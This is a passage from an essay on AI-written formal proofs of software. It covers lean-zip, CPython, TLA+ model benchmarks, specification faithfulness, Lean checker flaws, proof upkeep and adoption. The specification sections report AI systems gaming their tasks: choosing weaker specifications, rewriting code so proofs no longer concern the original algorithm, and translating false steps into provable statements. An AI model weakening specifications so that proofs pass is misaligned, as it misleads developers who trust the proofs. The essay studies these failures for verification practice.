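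Andrews and Zhang reduce the risk by also running every accepted statement against real Python, which exposed several valid proofs that were wrong about the real program. For example, the copy of Python's fast JSON encoder assumed that memory requests always succeed, but they can fail for a 16-terabyte string.

Copies also go out of date. If CPython's developers change a C function, the proof about its old Lean copy will still pass. Only a new comparison with the original would reveal that the theorem no longer describes the program.

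### Writing the code and the proof together

Nobody needs to copy a program that is already written in Lean. The main example is lean-zip, the compression library that Morrison's agents wrote as a replacement for zlib. Its theorem applies to the library's own source code and has roughly this form:

```
decompress(compress(data, level)) = data
```

It holds for every compression level and for any data smaller than 1 GiB. Users still have to trust Lean's compiler and its runtime, where fuzzing of an AI-written Lean compression library found the overflow described earlier.

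The reviewers' question about CPython, whether a broken version could pass, also applies here. A "compressor" that returned its input unchanged would satisfy the theorem, and only measuring file sizes would expose it. Lorica makes a similar point about speed. The proof establishes that an optimised version still behaves correctly, but a benchmark has to show that it is faster. The theorem also covers only data that lean-zip itself has compressed, so it does not constrain what the decompressor does with a malicious file from someone else, the case security engineers worry about most. The later proof that Linux's zlib code conforms to the published format uses a more demanding specification.

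Each way of connecting a proof to a program leaves something to trust:

| Project | Code | What the theorem is about | What connects it to the running program |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaProof Code on libsignal | Existing, unchanged | Compiled AArch64 program | A formal model of the processor |
| CPython | Existing, unchanged | An agent's Lean copy of each function | Tests and review |
| SymCrypt | New Rust code | A Lean version that a tool, Aeneas, generates from the Rust | Aeneas and the Rust compiler |
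| lean-zip | New Lean code | The program itself | Lean's compiler and runtime |

### Old code or new code?

The advantage of verifying old code is that people already use it. Signal's users did not have to install anything for the theorems about libsignal to matter to them, whereas lean-zip protects only people who switch to it. Switching also has drawbacks, such as lean-zip's higher memory use.

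Old code is harder to specify, because its developers often didn't decide how it should behave in unusual cases. Python has a reference manual but no precise definition, so in practice the language is whatever CPython does. An agent that finds strange behaviour has to decide whether it is a bug or something that programs rely on. Developers of new code can settle such questions before they write it.

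In *Agent-Driven Verification of Memory Safety for liblzma Decoder Components with VST* (2026), agents wrote and repaired proofs for liblzma, an old C compression library that many Linux systems use. The agents could propose changes to the specifications, but people had to approve each one. The finished proofs cover 22 functions and establish memory safety and partial functional correctness, meaning that a function gives the right result if it returns at all. Each proof assumes that callers respect the function's contract.

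The 2024 liblzma backdoor also shows the value of verifying compiled programs. The attacker hid it in test files, and the build process inserted it into the compiled library. A proof about the C source would not have exposed it, but an attempt to prove the compiled library correct would probably have failed at the altered code.

Developers of new code can also arrange it to suit the proof. *SafeJIT* (2026) describes an engine that translates programs into machine code as they run and is itself verified down to its machine code on two processors. The developers compile each part that generates code as a separate function, so changing one mostly requires re-checking only that function's proof. The RISC-V proof has about 221,000 lines of Lean for 6,500 lines of C, or 34 to 1. That is well below the ratio for the AI-written proof of xv6, an existing kernel, even when that proof is measured in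 its shorter Lean translation. This suggests that code written with proof in mind needs a shorter proof, but the two projects prove different things.

Good preparation does not keep a proof small for ever. For SafeJIT's two processors combined, the ratio of proof to code rose from 45 to 1 in the first version to 75 to 1, growing fastest in the parts that handle later optimisations. Fast code, old or new, is usually harder to reason about than simple code.

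## Can a model be trusted to write the specification?

Kleppmann expected AI to help people translate requirements into formal statements, and he thought the risk of losing subtleties in translation was manageable. Researchers have since found that language models often write statements that differ in meaning from the requirements, and that proof checkers accept proofs of them. Sometimes the formal model doesn't match the code, like a Lean version of `copy` that leaves out overlapping buffers, and sometimes the specification doesn't match what its author wanted. Mismatches with the code are easier to catch because anyone can run the program and compare its behavior with the model, but there is no program to run that shows what the author intended.

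### Formal models of the wrong program

Engineers at companies such as Amazon and Microsoft describe concurrent and distributed systems in a specification language called TLA+. A TLA+ description lists a system's variables, their starting values and the actions that can change them. A program called TLC explores the states those actions can reach. For a simple lock, the variables might record whether the lock is taken and what each thread is doing, and the actions might be requesting, acquiring and releasing the lock. TLC could then check that no reachable state has two threads holding the lock.

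Cheng, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *SysMoBench*, tested whether language models can write such descriptions from source code. Their benchmark has eleven systems, from a 175-line queue to the 5,360 lines with which ZooKeeper, a coordination service, elects a leader. Each description gets four scores:

- Syntax: how much of it parses.
- Runtime: the share of its actions that TLC can execute without an error.
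- Conformance: the share of the real program's actions that it reproduces. To measure this, the researchers add logging to the program, run it, and compare the log with the description.
- Invariants: the share of required properties, such as never having two threads hold the lock, that are true in every state TLC explores.

All four language models that Cheng and colleagues tested described a simple lock well, scoring at least 80% on conformance. On etcd's implementation of Raft, three of them never wrote a description that parsed, even with five attempts. Claude Sonnet 4's description parsed but reproduced only 8% of the program's actions. When the same model translated the code statement by statement, its description reproduced 15% of the actions and satisfied 92% of the required properties. A description can therefore satisfy nearly all the required properties and still be wrong about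 most of the program.

Those models are old. In 2026 the benchmark's team tested eleven newer ones and published the results in *Can LLMs model real world systems in TLA*, an article for SIGOPS, an association of operating-systems researchers. Nearly all the new descriptions parse, but the leading models average only about 46% on conformance and 41% on invariants.

The team thinks this happens because the models recite textbooks. When it asked Claude to describe etcd's version of Raft, the description ran and looked polished but was essentially the one in the appendix of the original Raft paper. That is of little use to etcd's developers, because researchers have already proved the published protocol correct and the bugs are in the implementations. The testing company Antithesis says it keeps finding bugs in every major Raft implementation it tests, and that many of these implementations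 depart from the paper or extend it (Antithesis' *Verifying formal models of Raft implementations* (2026)).

Claude Sonnet's description of ZooKeeper's leader election contained two mistakes. One was that when a server received a new vote from another server, the receiving server kept the old vote too, whereas in the real program it overwrites the old vote. Suppose five servers are voting, so a majority is three. B and C vote for X, D and E vote for Y, and A votes for X and then switches to Y. The program counts three votes for Y and two for X. In Sonnet's version, A's old vote still counts, so X and Y both have three votes, and TLC could report two leaders where the program would elect one.

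Sonnet also merged two steps into one. When a real server in round 1 receives a message from round 2, it moves to round 2 and then handles the message. In Sonnet's version, the server cannot accept a message from a later round, so the description never reaches some states that real servers enter in every election.

The extra votes would cause false alarms, which waste time but draw attention to the mistake. The missing states are more dangerous, because a proof covers only the states the formal model can reach. A proof about Sonnet's version could succeed even if the real program mishandled messages from later rounds.

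The 46% average is for language models used on their own. Code agents do much better, according to the SIGOPS article, because they can read a whole repository and choose what to describe. The team's agent, Specula, now has full marks on conformance and invariants, though the team also designed the benchmark.

Antithesis provides better evidence of progress, although it too is describing its own product. In November 2026 it published formal models of two production Raft libraries, from etcd and HashiCorp, which Claude Fable 5.2 had inferred from the code. The company compared the models with real runs of the libraries, fixing bugs in the code and gaps in the models until every run matched and it could prove the main safety properties. People chose which features to include and reviewed the properties. The proofs concern the libraries' designs, and only the test runs connect those designs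 to the code.

### Specifications that say something else

A theorem about an accurate formal model can still be the wrong theorem. In *The Limits of Machine-Certified Mathematics in the Age of Artificial Intelligence*, Karazoupis (2026) deliberately constructed an example from Goldbach's conjecture, which says that every even number greater than 2 is the sum of two primes. In Lean, subtracting a larger natural number from a smaller one gives 0, so 6 − 20 = 0. Karazoupis in effect required the sum of the two primes minus `n` to be 0, instead of requiring the sum to equal `n`. The primes 3 and 3 then work for every even number from 6 upwards. All six proof checkers in the experiment correctly accepted the proof, because the altered statement is true. But of 999,998 even numbers tested, 3 + 3 was the right answer only for 6.

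Language models make similar changes without being asked. *FaithformBench* (Cornish, Ghinassi and colleagues, 2026) tested eight systems that translate mathematics into Lean, four trained specially for the task and four general models, including Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.2. The benchmark pairs 12,784 correct steps from solutions to mathematics problems, ranging from school exercises to olympiad questions, with versions altered to be false. Each system translated both versions, and an automatic prover tried to prove or refute the results. If the prover can prove the translation of a false step, the translator must have changed its meaning.

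One step goes from 3^x = 5 to 45, presumably the value of 3^(x+2), which is 9 × 5. The altered version replaces 45 with 51. Given the correct step, a specialised system called Kimina properly declared x to be a real number. Given the false step, it declared x to be a natural number. No natural number satisfies 3^x = 5, since 3^1 is 3 and 3^2 is 9. Any conclusion follows from an impossible assumption, so the false claim about 51 became a theorem.

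All four specialised systems often turned false steps into provable statements, and the systems that were best at translating correct steps did this most often. The general models did it significantly less often. A likely reason is that training rewarded the specialised systems for statements that a prover could prove. The training scheme that Dalrymple and colleagues outlined in 2024 also rewards provable translations, so it would carry the same risk.

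The benchmark gives only a minimum rate of unfaithful translation. Suppose that, among N pairs of steps, *a* correct steps became false statements, *b* false steps became provable ones, and *c* translations were not valid Lean. Then at least this share of the 2N translations is unfaithful:

(*a* + *b* + *c*) / 2N

With invented figures of 1,000 pairs, *a* = 20, *b* = 300 and *c* = 80, the minimum is 20%. The true rate could be much higher. A translator that turned every true step into 0 = 0 and every false step into 0 = 1 would score perfectly, although its output would not express the meaning of the original.

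FaithformBench concerns mathematics, but an impossible assumption causes the same problem in a program's specification. If the specification of `copy` assumed that `cap` is 0 and that `n` is less than `cap`, no call could satisfy both assumptions. Every version of `copy` would then meet the specification, including one that overflows.

An agent that writes both the specification and the proof can choose an easier specification. In *TrustedCode*, Danial and Khan (2026) had Claude Sonnet 4 translate ten short Python functions into WhyML, a language for verification, and write their specifications. When a demanding requirement was too hard, the model fell back on the simplest one available. To verify a function that sums an array, it eventually replaced the loop with a recursive function, so the proof no longer concerned the original algorithm. This is weak evidence because the study covered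 only ten functions and used an old model, but Claude Opus 5.5's first theorems about CPython were also often too weak.

To measure how often this happens, researchers need a way to compare specifications. *VerusEval* (2026) compares a language model's contract for a Rust function with a trusted reference contract for the same function, and uses Verus to test whether each implies the other. Suppose the reference for `copy` requires that whenever `n` ≤ `cap`, the first `n` bytes of `dst` end up equal to those of `src`. A contract that only requires `dst` to keep its length is too weak, because it does not imply the reference. One that requires equal bytes for every `n` is too strong, and the real `copy` would fail it.

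Other benchmarks check contracts against example inputs and outputs, which can expose mistakes only on those examples. The reference covers every input, but somebody has to write it. Comparing against a reference can therefore rank language models, but cannot check a new specification for a program that has none. *The Faithfulness Gap* (2026) proposes a test for mathematical statements that needs no reference, but warns that relying on it uncritically could spread subtle errors through formal libraries.

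*How Powerful are LLMs in Generating Formal Program Specifications?* (2026) raises another difficulty, which is that verification can fail either because the specification is wrong or because the prover is too weak to prove a correct one. The paper's experiments therefore first use specifications written by people to find the most reliable prover, then use that prover to judge specifications written by six language models.

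Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026) argue in *Navier–Stokes Lost in Translation* that OpenAI's Lean proof about the equations of fluid flow does not correspond to its written proof. They also argue that resolving the ambiguities in mathematical prose is harder than any computational problem, including deciding whether a program will ever halt. These objections matter less for software, because a proof about a program doesn't need to follow an argument in English as long as the theorem is right. A developer who finds a requirement ambiguous can also ask the person who wrote it, while an algorithm that has only the text cannot.

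### What the remedies cost

Developers can avoid some of these mistakes by translating the code with a conventional program instead of a language model. Aeneas, which Microsoft used for SymCrypt, translates Rust into Lean this way. Once such a tool exists, translating another program takes almost no human time, though users have to trust the tool and it handles only one language. A language model's translation gives no such assurance. *TLA-Verus* (2026), a review on the distributed systems blog Metadata, describes a project that translates TLA+ specifications into Verus and has agents prove them. The reviewer objects that nothing establishes that the Verus version has the same meaning as the original.

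Testing the formal model against the program takes a few days. One of SysMoBench's researchers took four days to add etcd's Raft to the benchmark, and an outside contributor took four to add another system. They spent most of that time making the programs log their actions. Cheng and colleagues say that an expert needs months or years to write a formal model of such a system by hand. But the tests cover only what the program does while its actions are being logged. In one run, the program never used a particular way of acquiring a lock, so the test did not check that part of the formal model.

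Tests can also expose a bad specification. Evaluating Karazoupis's statement for `n` = 20 immediately shows that it accepts 3 and 3 as a pair that adds up to 20.

Reading the trusted base takes longer, about six and a half working weeks for the Signal proofs at 100 lines an hour. That is little compared with the 11 person-years of the seL4 proof, so the figures support Kleppmann for software this important. The time would be harder to justify for a program whose requirements change every few months, since someone would have to read the changed parts each time.

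People also do not always do the reading. The company Axiom announced a Lean proof of the classification of finite simple groups, one of the longest proofs in mathematics. Its statement depends on about 5,600 lines of AI-generated definitions, which would take 56 hours to read at the same pace. Kevin Buzzard, the mathematician who runs the Xena blog, had not met anyone who claimed to have checked the definitions of its most exotic groups. He thinks the strongest evidence that the statement is right is that Axiom's system proved it, presumably because a mistake in one of the groups would probably have made the theorem false. That reasoning works for a precise and demanding theorem but fails for a weak one, as in the 3^x = 5 example, where the mistake made the proof possible.

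Taking specifications from tests that other people have already written, as Anthropic and Theorem did with fuzz tests, requires the least human time.

| Remedy | What it protects against | Human time | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mechanical translation | A formal model that doesn't match the code | Almost none per program once the tool exists | Mistakes in the tool |
| Testing against the program | Mainly a formal model that doesn't match the code | About four days per system in SysMoBench | Behaviour that no test run triggers |
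| Reading the trusted base | Both kinds of mismatch | About 260 hours for Signal, at 100 lines an hour | Whatever the reader overlooks |
| Specifications from existing tests | A specification invented by the language model | Almost none | Requirements that nobody wrote a test for |

### When the checker is wrong

A faithful specification doesn't help if the proof checker accepts false proofs. The Lean flaw behind Kumar's "disproof" of the Collatz conjecture concerned types defined in terms of themselves. In a family tree, for example, each person might have a list of children, each of whom is the root of a smaller tree. To process such a definition, Lean's checker generates an extra type. If a parameter of the original type appeared nowhere in its data, the extra type omitted it, and the checker never examined the expression supplied for it. Supplying a meaningless expression made it possible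 to prove a contradiction, from which every other statement follows.

Ordinary Lean code could not trigger the flaw, because an earlier stage of Lean examines those parameters. An attacker had to write a program that sent the definition directly to the checker. Kiran Gopinathan reported a short version of the exploit on 28 July 2026, the developers pushed a fix an hour later, and de Moura published an account on 1 August. According to Lean's release notes, the exploit worked even against comparator. Comparator had not been vulnerable to another flaw, which Patrick Hulin found with the help of GPT-5.6 Sol and the developers fixed on 22 July (Lean (2026)).

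AI has made such flaws easier to find. Daniel Selsam of OpenAI used an AI specialised in cybersecurity to find several more mistakes in Lean's checker. In September the security company Trail of Bits, also with the help of GPT-5.6, found that Lean would accept a nonsensical proof of Fermat's Last Theorem as correct (Trail of Bits' *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (2026)). The fault was in a function for cutting up text, outside the checker.

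Experts disagree about how much a second checker helps. In *Why is it all in the kernel?*, Paulson (2026) wrote on 30 July that he knew of no case of an independent checker catching an error that a proof assistant's own checker had missed. Paulson, who created Isabelle, favours its design, in which only a small protected core can create theorems and nobody has to store whole proofs to check them again. Two days later, de Moura reported that nanoda, the independent checker, had caught all the mistakes that Selsam found, which is evidence against Paulson's claim. The mistakes came from deliberate searches for flaws, so they show that a second checker can stop an attack, but not how often one would be needed.

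By October, Lean came with four additional checkers and a single command that ran them all. Claude wrote one of them, con-leche, and proved, under heavy supervision by Joachim Breitner, that it never accepts a contradiction, provided that ordinary set theory is consistent (de Moura (2026), in *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels*). The proof does not cover the compiler that turns con-leche into a running program. Breitner therefore used AI to translate con-leche into Rust and proved that the Rust version follows the same algorithm. A compiler bug could now make both versions accept a false proof only if Lean's compiler and Rust's had matching faults. Con-leche checks Lean's 2.5-million-line mathematics library in about 100 seconds, but de Moura says that the current way of running external checkers will not scale to the largest AI-written proofs, which exceed 50 million lines.

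Xena advises readers of AI-written Lean to ask four questions, which Artificial Wasteland's *The Footprint Moved* quotes in full. In short, they are:

1. Does the formal statement match the informal one?
2. Does the code compile?
3. Does it prove the theorem as stated?
4. Does it exploit a bug in Lean's checker?

Computers can do most of the work on the last three questions. Comparator helps with the third and the additional checkers with the fourth. Compiling can require a powerful machine, however. When Anthropic asked Buzzard to look at its 13-million-line proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, his own machine ran out of memory, and the company had to lend him one with 96 processor cores and 500 gigabytes of memory. Buzzard also advises isolating the code before compiling it, since compiling an AI's code means running it.

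Karazoupis's version of Goldbach's conjecture would pass all three of these tests and fail only the first question, which takes a person who understands both the mathematics and Lean to answer. OpenAI's release of 722 papers in October shows why that person is needed even when nobody is trying to deceive. About 290 of its theorems came with Lean code, and in about 38 of those cases the code does not state the paper's main theorem. OpenAI had not claimed that it did. One paper claims to prove Lech's multiplicity conjecture, an algebra question from 1960, but the main theorem in its Lean file is only the paper's Corollary 5.4, so Lean has not confirmed the main result.

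## What else keeps companies from verifying their software?

Cost is only one reason companies don't verify their software. *Toward Practical Deductive Verification* draws on interviews with 29 people who verify programs, most of them researchers. Ten questioned whether the benefits justify the cost, and one called verification "ridiculously expensive". But twelve described trouble keeping proofs up to date, nine had to change their code because a tool did not support some feature of the language, and eight struggled to connect verified code to unverified code. Cheap proofs would address the cost but only some of these other problems.

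### Keeping proofs up to date

An edit can break a proof even if the program behaves as before. *How Stable Are LLM-Generated Proofs Under Program Refactoring?* moved code in small Lean programs into helper functions and re-checked the old proofs. On average, 4.3% of the human-written proofs still passed, as did 13% to 27% of the proofs by specialised AI provers. Changing a single name fixed 109 of the 139 failures on which the researchers tried it.

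*Foundational Refinement Proofs for EVM Bytecode, at the Price of Tokens* (Lazaropoulos and Paraskevopoulou, 2026) measured proof repairs on a larger program, the Safe wallet for the Ethereum blockchain. OpenAI's Codex agent first proved that the compiled wallet behaves as a readable specification says it should. The researchers then moved the source code back to an earlier version and forward again, one change at a time, and had the agent repair the proof after each step. They also tried two changes to the compiler's settings.

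| Change to Safe | Source lines added / removed | Agent's time | Human prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (the first proof) | – | 18 h 14 min | 2 |
| Back to an earlier version | 11 / 58 | 1 h 41 min | 1 |
| First update | 24 / 10 | 44 min | 1 |
| Second update | 28 / 0 | 39 min | 1 |
| Third update | 6 / 1 | 1 h 23 min | 1 |
| Higher optimisation setting | 0 | 28 min | 1 |
| Different compiler pipeline | 0 | 11 h 3 min | 14 |

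Repairing the proof after each source change took 4% to 9% as long as the first proof, and the number of lines did not predict the time well. A library that merged 500 such changes a year would need about 560 hours of agent time, or less if its developers repaired the proof once per release. The new compiler pipeline required far more work because it rearranged the whole program, and the repaired theorem also needed an extra condition. For a proof about compiled code, changing the compiler can therefore require more than half as much work as the original proof.

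Some changes also make an old invariant false. *AI-Assisted Completion of CertiGC Proofs* (Wang, 2026) describes such a case in a verified garbage collector, a program that finds and reclaims memory no longer in use. The collector sorts objects by age and mostly searches the young ones. The old proof relied on no old object ever pointing to a younger one, which was true as long as programs never altered an object after creating it. The new version allows alterations, so a program can store the address of a new object inside an old one. A collector that did not look there might discard the new object while the program still needed it. The collector therefore keeps a list of such pointers.

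Codex proposed the new invariant, which requires every pointer from an older object to a younger one to be on the list, and repaired the proofs. Wang had to decide whether that was the right requirement. Keeping the old invariant as an assumption would have made the proof easier, but it would have excluded the programs that the change was meant to support. The old assumption was still in part of the specification when Rocq accepted the main theorem, and only a later audit found it. Wang did not measure whether the agent saved time.

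Teams that verify their code seem to keep the proofs current. *Using Proof Dependencies to Manage Verification Projects* (2026) scored real projects at points throughout their history. In most, the proof score soon neared 100% and stayed there, because developers rarely added unproved assumptions. In some projects, though, the specification score stayed low throughout.

### Languages and threads without a usable formal model

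Banks and governments still run a great deal of COBOL, a language with no adequate formal model. *How Could Formal Verification Help with Cyber Resilience?*, an essay on the obstacles to verification, explains that every vendor added its own extensions, so each version needs a separate model. Researchers who attempted a formal model of COBOL in the 1990s said it covered only 40% of the language.

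AI makes such models easier to write, as Claude's description of x86 suggests, but someone would still have to test each one against the vendor's compiler. The essay also discusses having AI rewrite old programs in a language with better tools, but proving that the new program behaves like the old one still requires a formal model of COBOL. Verifying the compiled programs might be easier, since one model of the mainframe's processor could serve every vendor's version.

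Programs with several threads are also difficult to verify because one thread might free a buffer while `copy` is still writing to it in another. According to the essay, the multicore version of seL4 remains unverified because researchers lack good ways to reason about such systems. That is too pessimistic now that agents have verified xv6, which also runs on several cores.

Agents still find this kind of proof hard. *VerusWeave* (Ribeiro, Afonso and colleagues, 2026) deleted parts of the proofs from concurrent Rust programs and gave four coding agents 20 minutes to restore them. Using GPT-5.6 Luna, the agents filled 75% to 85% of the gaps when given them one at a time, but repaired only 29% to 47% of modules when they had to fill all the gaps at once. Stronger models with more time would probably do better, since Kan and colleagues' agent needed several hours for its hardest lemmas. Models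 also have little to learn from, because few public projects use these features of Verus. Ribeiro and colleagues found so few that they had to borrow examples from Verus's own repository.

### Proofs that do not fit together

Suppose one team has proved `copy` correct in Rocq, and another is using Lean to verify a program that calls it. Lean cannot use the Rocq proof, so the second team must either prove the result again or assume it. This part of the problem is getting easier. An agent has already translated the whole xv6 proof from Rocq to Lean, and Lean checks the translated proof independently.

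Proofs that rest on different formal models are harder to combine. Some models of C treat memory as one long row of bytes, while others treat each allocation as a separate block. Suppose `copy` compared its two pointers to see whether the buffers overlap. In the first kind of model, the comparison always has a result. In the second, it may have none when the pointers refer to different blocks, so a proof about `copy` in one model may not hold in the other. Galois' *Formal Verification Has Become Essential* calls this "Formal Babel" and says that there are dozens of incompatible models of C, of memory and of concurrency. It recommends that researchers agree on one extensible model for each major language. Galois sells this kind of work, but recent projects support its claim. Anthropic proved its no-crash theorems in Rocq about RISC-V programs, while Zellic works in Lean on x86.

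All Ethereum programs run on the same precisely defined machine, and each can write only to its own storage. This let Lazaropoulos and Paraskevopoulou prove theorems about a program that hold whatever code it calls, verified or not. C offers no such protection, because a faulty function can overwrite its caller's memory.

### Build systems and certification

Verified code also has to fit the way a company already works. Researchers spent ten years on miTLS, a verified implementation of the protocol that secures web connections, but few people use it. According to *How Could Formal Verification Help with Cyber Resilience?*, one reason is that its functions differ from those of OpenSSL, the usual choice, so developers would have to rewrite their applications. According to the same essay, the style of the generated code was an obstacle when Firefox adopted HACL\*, a verified cryptographic library.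 An interviewee in *Toward Practical Deductive Verification* had seen engineers reject generated code because "No human would write this."

AI could remove much of this friction by adapting verified code to an existing interface and style, then repairing the proof. According to a June 2026 presentation by Lean's developers, Microsoft's SymCrypt team instead verifies the Rust that engineers write, without restricting them to a subset of the language chosen for proof.

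Slow checking is another problem. One interviewee gets annoyed when a proof takes more than ten seconds to check. Lean takes 11 minutes to check the Safe proof and 46 to check one about the Uniswap exchange. Proofs can still fit into build systems, and eleven interviewees had used automatic re-checking or similar build tools on their projects and found them very useful. Long checks could run overnight, but developers wouldn't learn of a broken proof until the next day.

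Certification rules leave some room for proofs. DO-333, a 2011 supplement to the aviation industry's software standard, lets manufacturers replace some tests with formal analysis if they can justify the method. It came out long before AI could produce sizable proofs, so the first companies to submit AI-written ones would probably have to persuade the certifier that it doesn't matter who wrote a proof if a proof checker has accepted it.

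### Who pays for bugs that never happen

Users bear most of the cost of bugs, so a developer may have little reason to verify software even when the proof is worth its price. If the maintainers of an open-source project such as OpenSSL verified it, every company that uses it would benefit, so each would prefer that somebody else paid. Managers also have trouble seeing the return, because the benefit of a successful proof is that incidents don't happen. Six of the 29 interviewees said it was hard to persuade people outside the field that verification is valuable.

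Lower prices weaken the first two problems, since one outsider can now afford to do the work for everyone. Anthropic and Theorem did so for parts of 123 libraries. But the libraries' maintainers now have to review the patches, and someone has to repair the proofs after each release. The work on Safe suggests that a small update needs only modest computing. The person who approves a changed theorem still has to understand it, though, and 19 of the interviewees said that verification demands a great deal of expertise.

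### Wayne's explanation from 2019

Hillel Wayne, a consultant who teaches formal methods, gave an older account of these obstacles in *Why Don't People Use Formal Methods?* (2019). The essay considers both verifying code and verifying designs (for example, with TLA+).

Wayne's main explanation for why companies don't verify their code was that proofs are "obnoxiously hard". IronFleet, a Microsoft project using some of the best tools of its day, produced 5,000 lines of verified code in 3.7 person-years, or about four lines a day. Codex took 18 hours to verify the 657 lines of source code in the Safe wallet, although it started with a specification and a library of useful lemmas. AI has removed most of this obstacle for programs of that size.

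Wayne also blamed programming languages. If a program sets `a` to true and then calls a function, `a` may no longer be true afterwards, because the function or another thread might have changed it. Agents can work through the extra cases this creates, as the proofs about machine code show. Wayne also cited the difficulty of finding the right specification, which remains a problem for the software that Galois says has no clear requirements.

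Wayne wrote that most companies need software that is 90%, 95% or 99% correct, and that testing and careful review achieve this far more cheaply than proof. Cleanroom, a method based on documentation and code review without proofs, can reduce bugs to fewer than one per thousand lines. AI makes testing cheaper too, so proof now competes with a cheaper alternative than it did in 2019. But the remaining bugs matter more when attackers can use AI to search for them.

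Wayne thought the obstacle to verifying designs was social. Programmers distrust a description that isn't connected to the code, and they doubt that writing one would help. AI can now help make that connection, as it did for Antithesis's formal models of two Raft libraries, but programmers may still not see the point. Wayne's view had changed little by July 2026, according to YouTube Summaries' *Formal methods, TLA+ and what AI can't specify* (2026), a machine-written digest of an interview. Wayne considered full formal methods excessive for AI-written code, and recommended lighter ones and tests that check a stated property on random inputs. Wayne was about to join Antithesis, which sells testing and sponsored the interview, as the Pragmatic Engineer show notes disclose.

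### Is verification becoming mainstream?

In the year since Kleppmann's prediction, interest in formal verification has grown and more engineers are using formal tools to find bugs. But few companies are known to ship code with proofs that they keep up to date.

The best figures on interest come from Lean's developers, who have a stake in them. In June 2026 they counted more than 250,000 installations, 143,000 through the code editor VS Code and 107,000 through Open VSX, a source of extensions for similar editors. Anyone who uses both is counted twice. More than 9,000 GitHub repositories depended on Lean, but many of them contain mathematics. The developers name Amazon, Google, Microsoft, Mistral, Nethermind and Galois as users, but don't say how many of these companies' products contain proved code. Ordinary programming in Lean is still at an early stage. In Leangineering's *I built the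 RealWorld app in Lean 4* (2026), a developer built a standard web application entirely in Lean and judged it "somewhat" ready for production and "partly" correct by construction.

Developer surveys contain little information about formal proof. Sonar, which sells code-checking tools, surveyed more than 1,100 developers in 2026 and found that 96% did not fully trust AI-generated code, but only 48% always verified it before committing it. "Verify" here means any kind of check, so the result shows that developers want assurance but not that they use formal methods to get it.

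Security auditors are increasingly using formal tools, but mainly to find bugs. *The Growing Use of Formal Verification in Software Security Audits* (2026) describes how the audit firm Least Authority uses Lean and automatic solvers to look for violations, which experienced auditors then trace back to the code. The firm avoids promising more because an audit lasts only a few weeks, clients often have no full specification and keep changing their code, and most of the tools that translate the code are unverified. Least Authority has a commercial interest in formal methods, so its caution is fairly credible. Tolmach and Klaus, who work for a verification company, similarly say that AI and formal methods together are excellent at finding bugs, but that a list of fixed bugs does not show that the code is correct.

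A few large companies have proofs for code in use. Amazon's Clean Rooms service, which lets companies analyse data together, adds random noise to results to protect individuals' privacy. More than 12,000 lines of Lean prove that the noise has the right distribution. This matters because earlier systems leaked private data through rounding errors. Microsoft revises its SymCrypt proofs as engineers optimise the code for new processors. Son Ho, who works on the project, says "We are verifying code faster than we can write it." Both examples come from Lean's presentation, and both concern small, mathematical components with unusually clear requirements.

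Ethereum is the one place where upkeep hardly matters, because nobody can alter a program's code once it is on the blockchain. Five of the nine larger programs that Lazaropoulos and Paraskevopoulou verified match code already running there, apart from a few values fixed at deployment and, in one case, an identifying hash. The proofs for these five will not go out of date, but Codex wrote them for a research project, and the companies behind the programs would need new or repaired proofs for their next versions.

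## How capable must the AI be for the forecasts to come true?

Forecasters expect AI to do more than write proofs. Someone also has to divide a large theorem into lemmas, describe the language or machine formally, state what the program should do, and keep a long project on course. The forecasts differ in how many of these jobs AI would do. In 2023 Tegmark and Omohundro left the specification to people and expected AI to do everything after it. In Dalrymple's 2024 proposal, AI models also help experts write the formal model and the specification. Verifying Linux by 2027, the target attributed to Irving, would require AI to do nearly all of the work, because there are too few specialists to guide proofs about tens of millions of lines.

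### What models can do on their own

The table sets a strong result on real code for each ability beside the work that people still did.

| Ability | Strong result | What people still did |
|---|---|---|
| Finding proofs of stated lemmas | An agent proved all 4,257 lemmas in the core of Iris | Wrote every definition and lemma |
| Inventing lemmas and invariants | Claude proved 239 compiled programs free of crashes | Chose the property to prove |
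| Building formal models | Claude inferred models of two Raft libraries from their code | Chose the features to include and reviewed the properties |
| Writing faithful specifications | An agent wrote the specifications for Signal's code | Guided the agent and reviewed every specification |
| Managing a project for weeks | Agents verified the xv6 kernel in 102 days | Designed the main abstractions and wrote 6,058 prompts |

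Models need the least help when the lemmas they must prove are already stated. *Opus 4.6 is great at formal proofs (Rocq/Lean4)* (Stérin, 2026) describes giving Claude the 260 lemmas of a Rocq proof about the busy beaver problem, which asks how long a simple machine with a given number of states can run before it stops. With no human input beyond the prompt, Claude proved 258 of them, and 70% of its proofs were shorter than the originals. AutoReal proved about half of the seL4 theorems it was tested on, which suggests that smaller models are much weaker at this.

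The ability to invent lemmas is harder to assess, because models often have an existing explanation of why the code works. *Machine-Generated Code Deserves Machine-Checked Proofs* mentions a Microsoft team that used language models to verify about 50 textbook algorithms and data structures in F\*, a language designed for verification. In weeks, the team produced over 100,000 lines of proof, or about 2,000 per algorithm. But textbooks explain why their algorithms work, and often state the loop invariant. The 239 no-crash proofs are better evidence of invention, because Claude had no such explanation for most of that code.

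Specifications need the most human attention. Tolmach and Klaus cite a study in which an agent's Lean versions of graduate-level mathematical statements compiled 89.5% of the time but were faithful to the originals only 60.5% of the time. In another study they cite, language models wrote Verus specifications that left out assumptions about the input, accepted wrong outputs or rejected right ones. Other models, used as judges, missed a quarter of these failures. If four in ten specifications were wrong and a judge missed a quarter of those, one in ten would be wrong without anyone noticing. A second model can therefore reduce how much people have to read, but it can't yet replace human review for software that matters.

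The xv6 researchers sent their agents about 59 prompts a day. That is a lot of supervision, though the project was unusually ambitious. The best evidence that models can work for weeks with much less supervision comes from mathematics.

### Three weeks without a specialist

Dmitriy Traytel works on a project that builds tools to connect AI agents to Isabelle. In the summer of 2026, Traytel wanted a long task that Claude could do with little supervision, and chose a subject outside Traytel's expertise to avoid being tempted to check on the agent every hour. The task, described in *A Summer with Claude and Relative Arbitrage* (Traytel 2026), was to formalise the main result of a new financial mathematics paper that Traytel's second cousin had co-written. Relative arbitrage is a precise version of the idea of beating the market.

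The prompt was more or less one line, asking Claude to formalise the paper in Isabelle using a tool that gives agents a live view of the proof. Traytel then mostly encouraged Claude to keep going, and occasionally suggested checking the Archive of Formal Proofs, a public collection of Isabelle proofs, before formalising a new concept. Claude Fable 5 drafted as much as it could until it reached its usage limit, and Claude Opus 5 continued the proof using Fable's notes and plans. Claude ran almost without a break and finished in three weeks, with over 100,000 lines.

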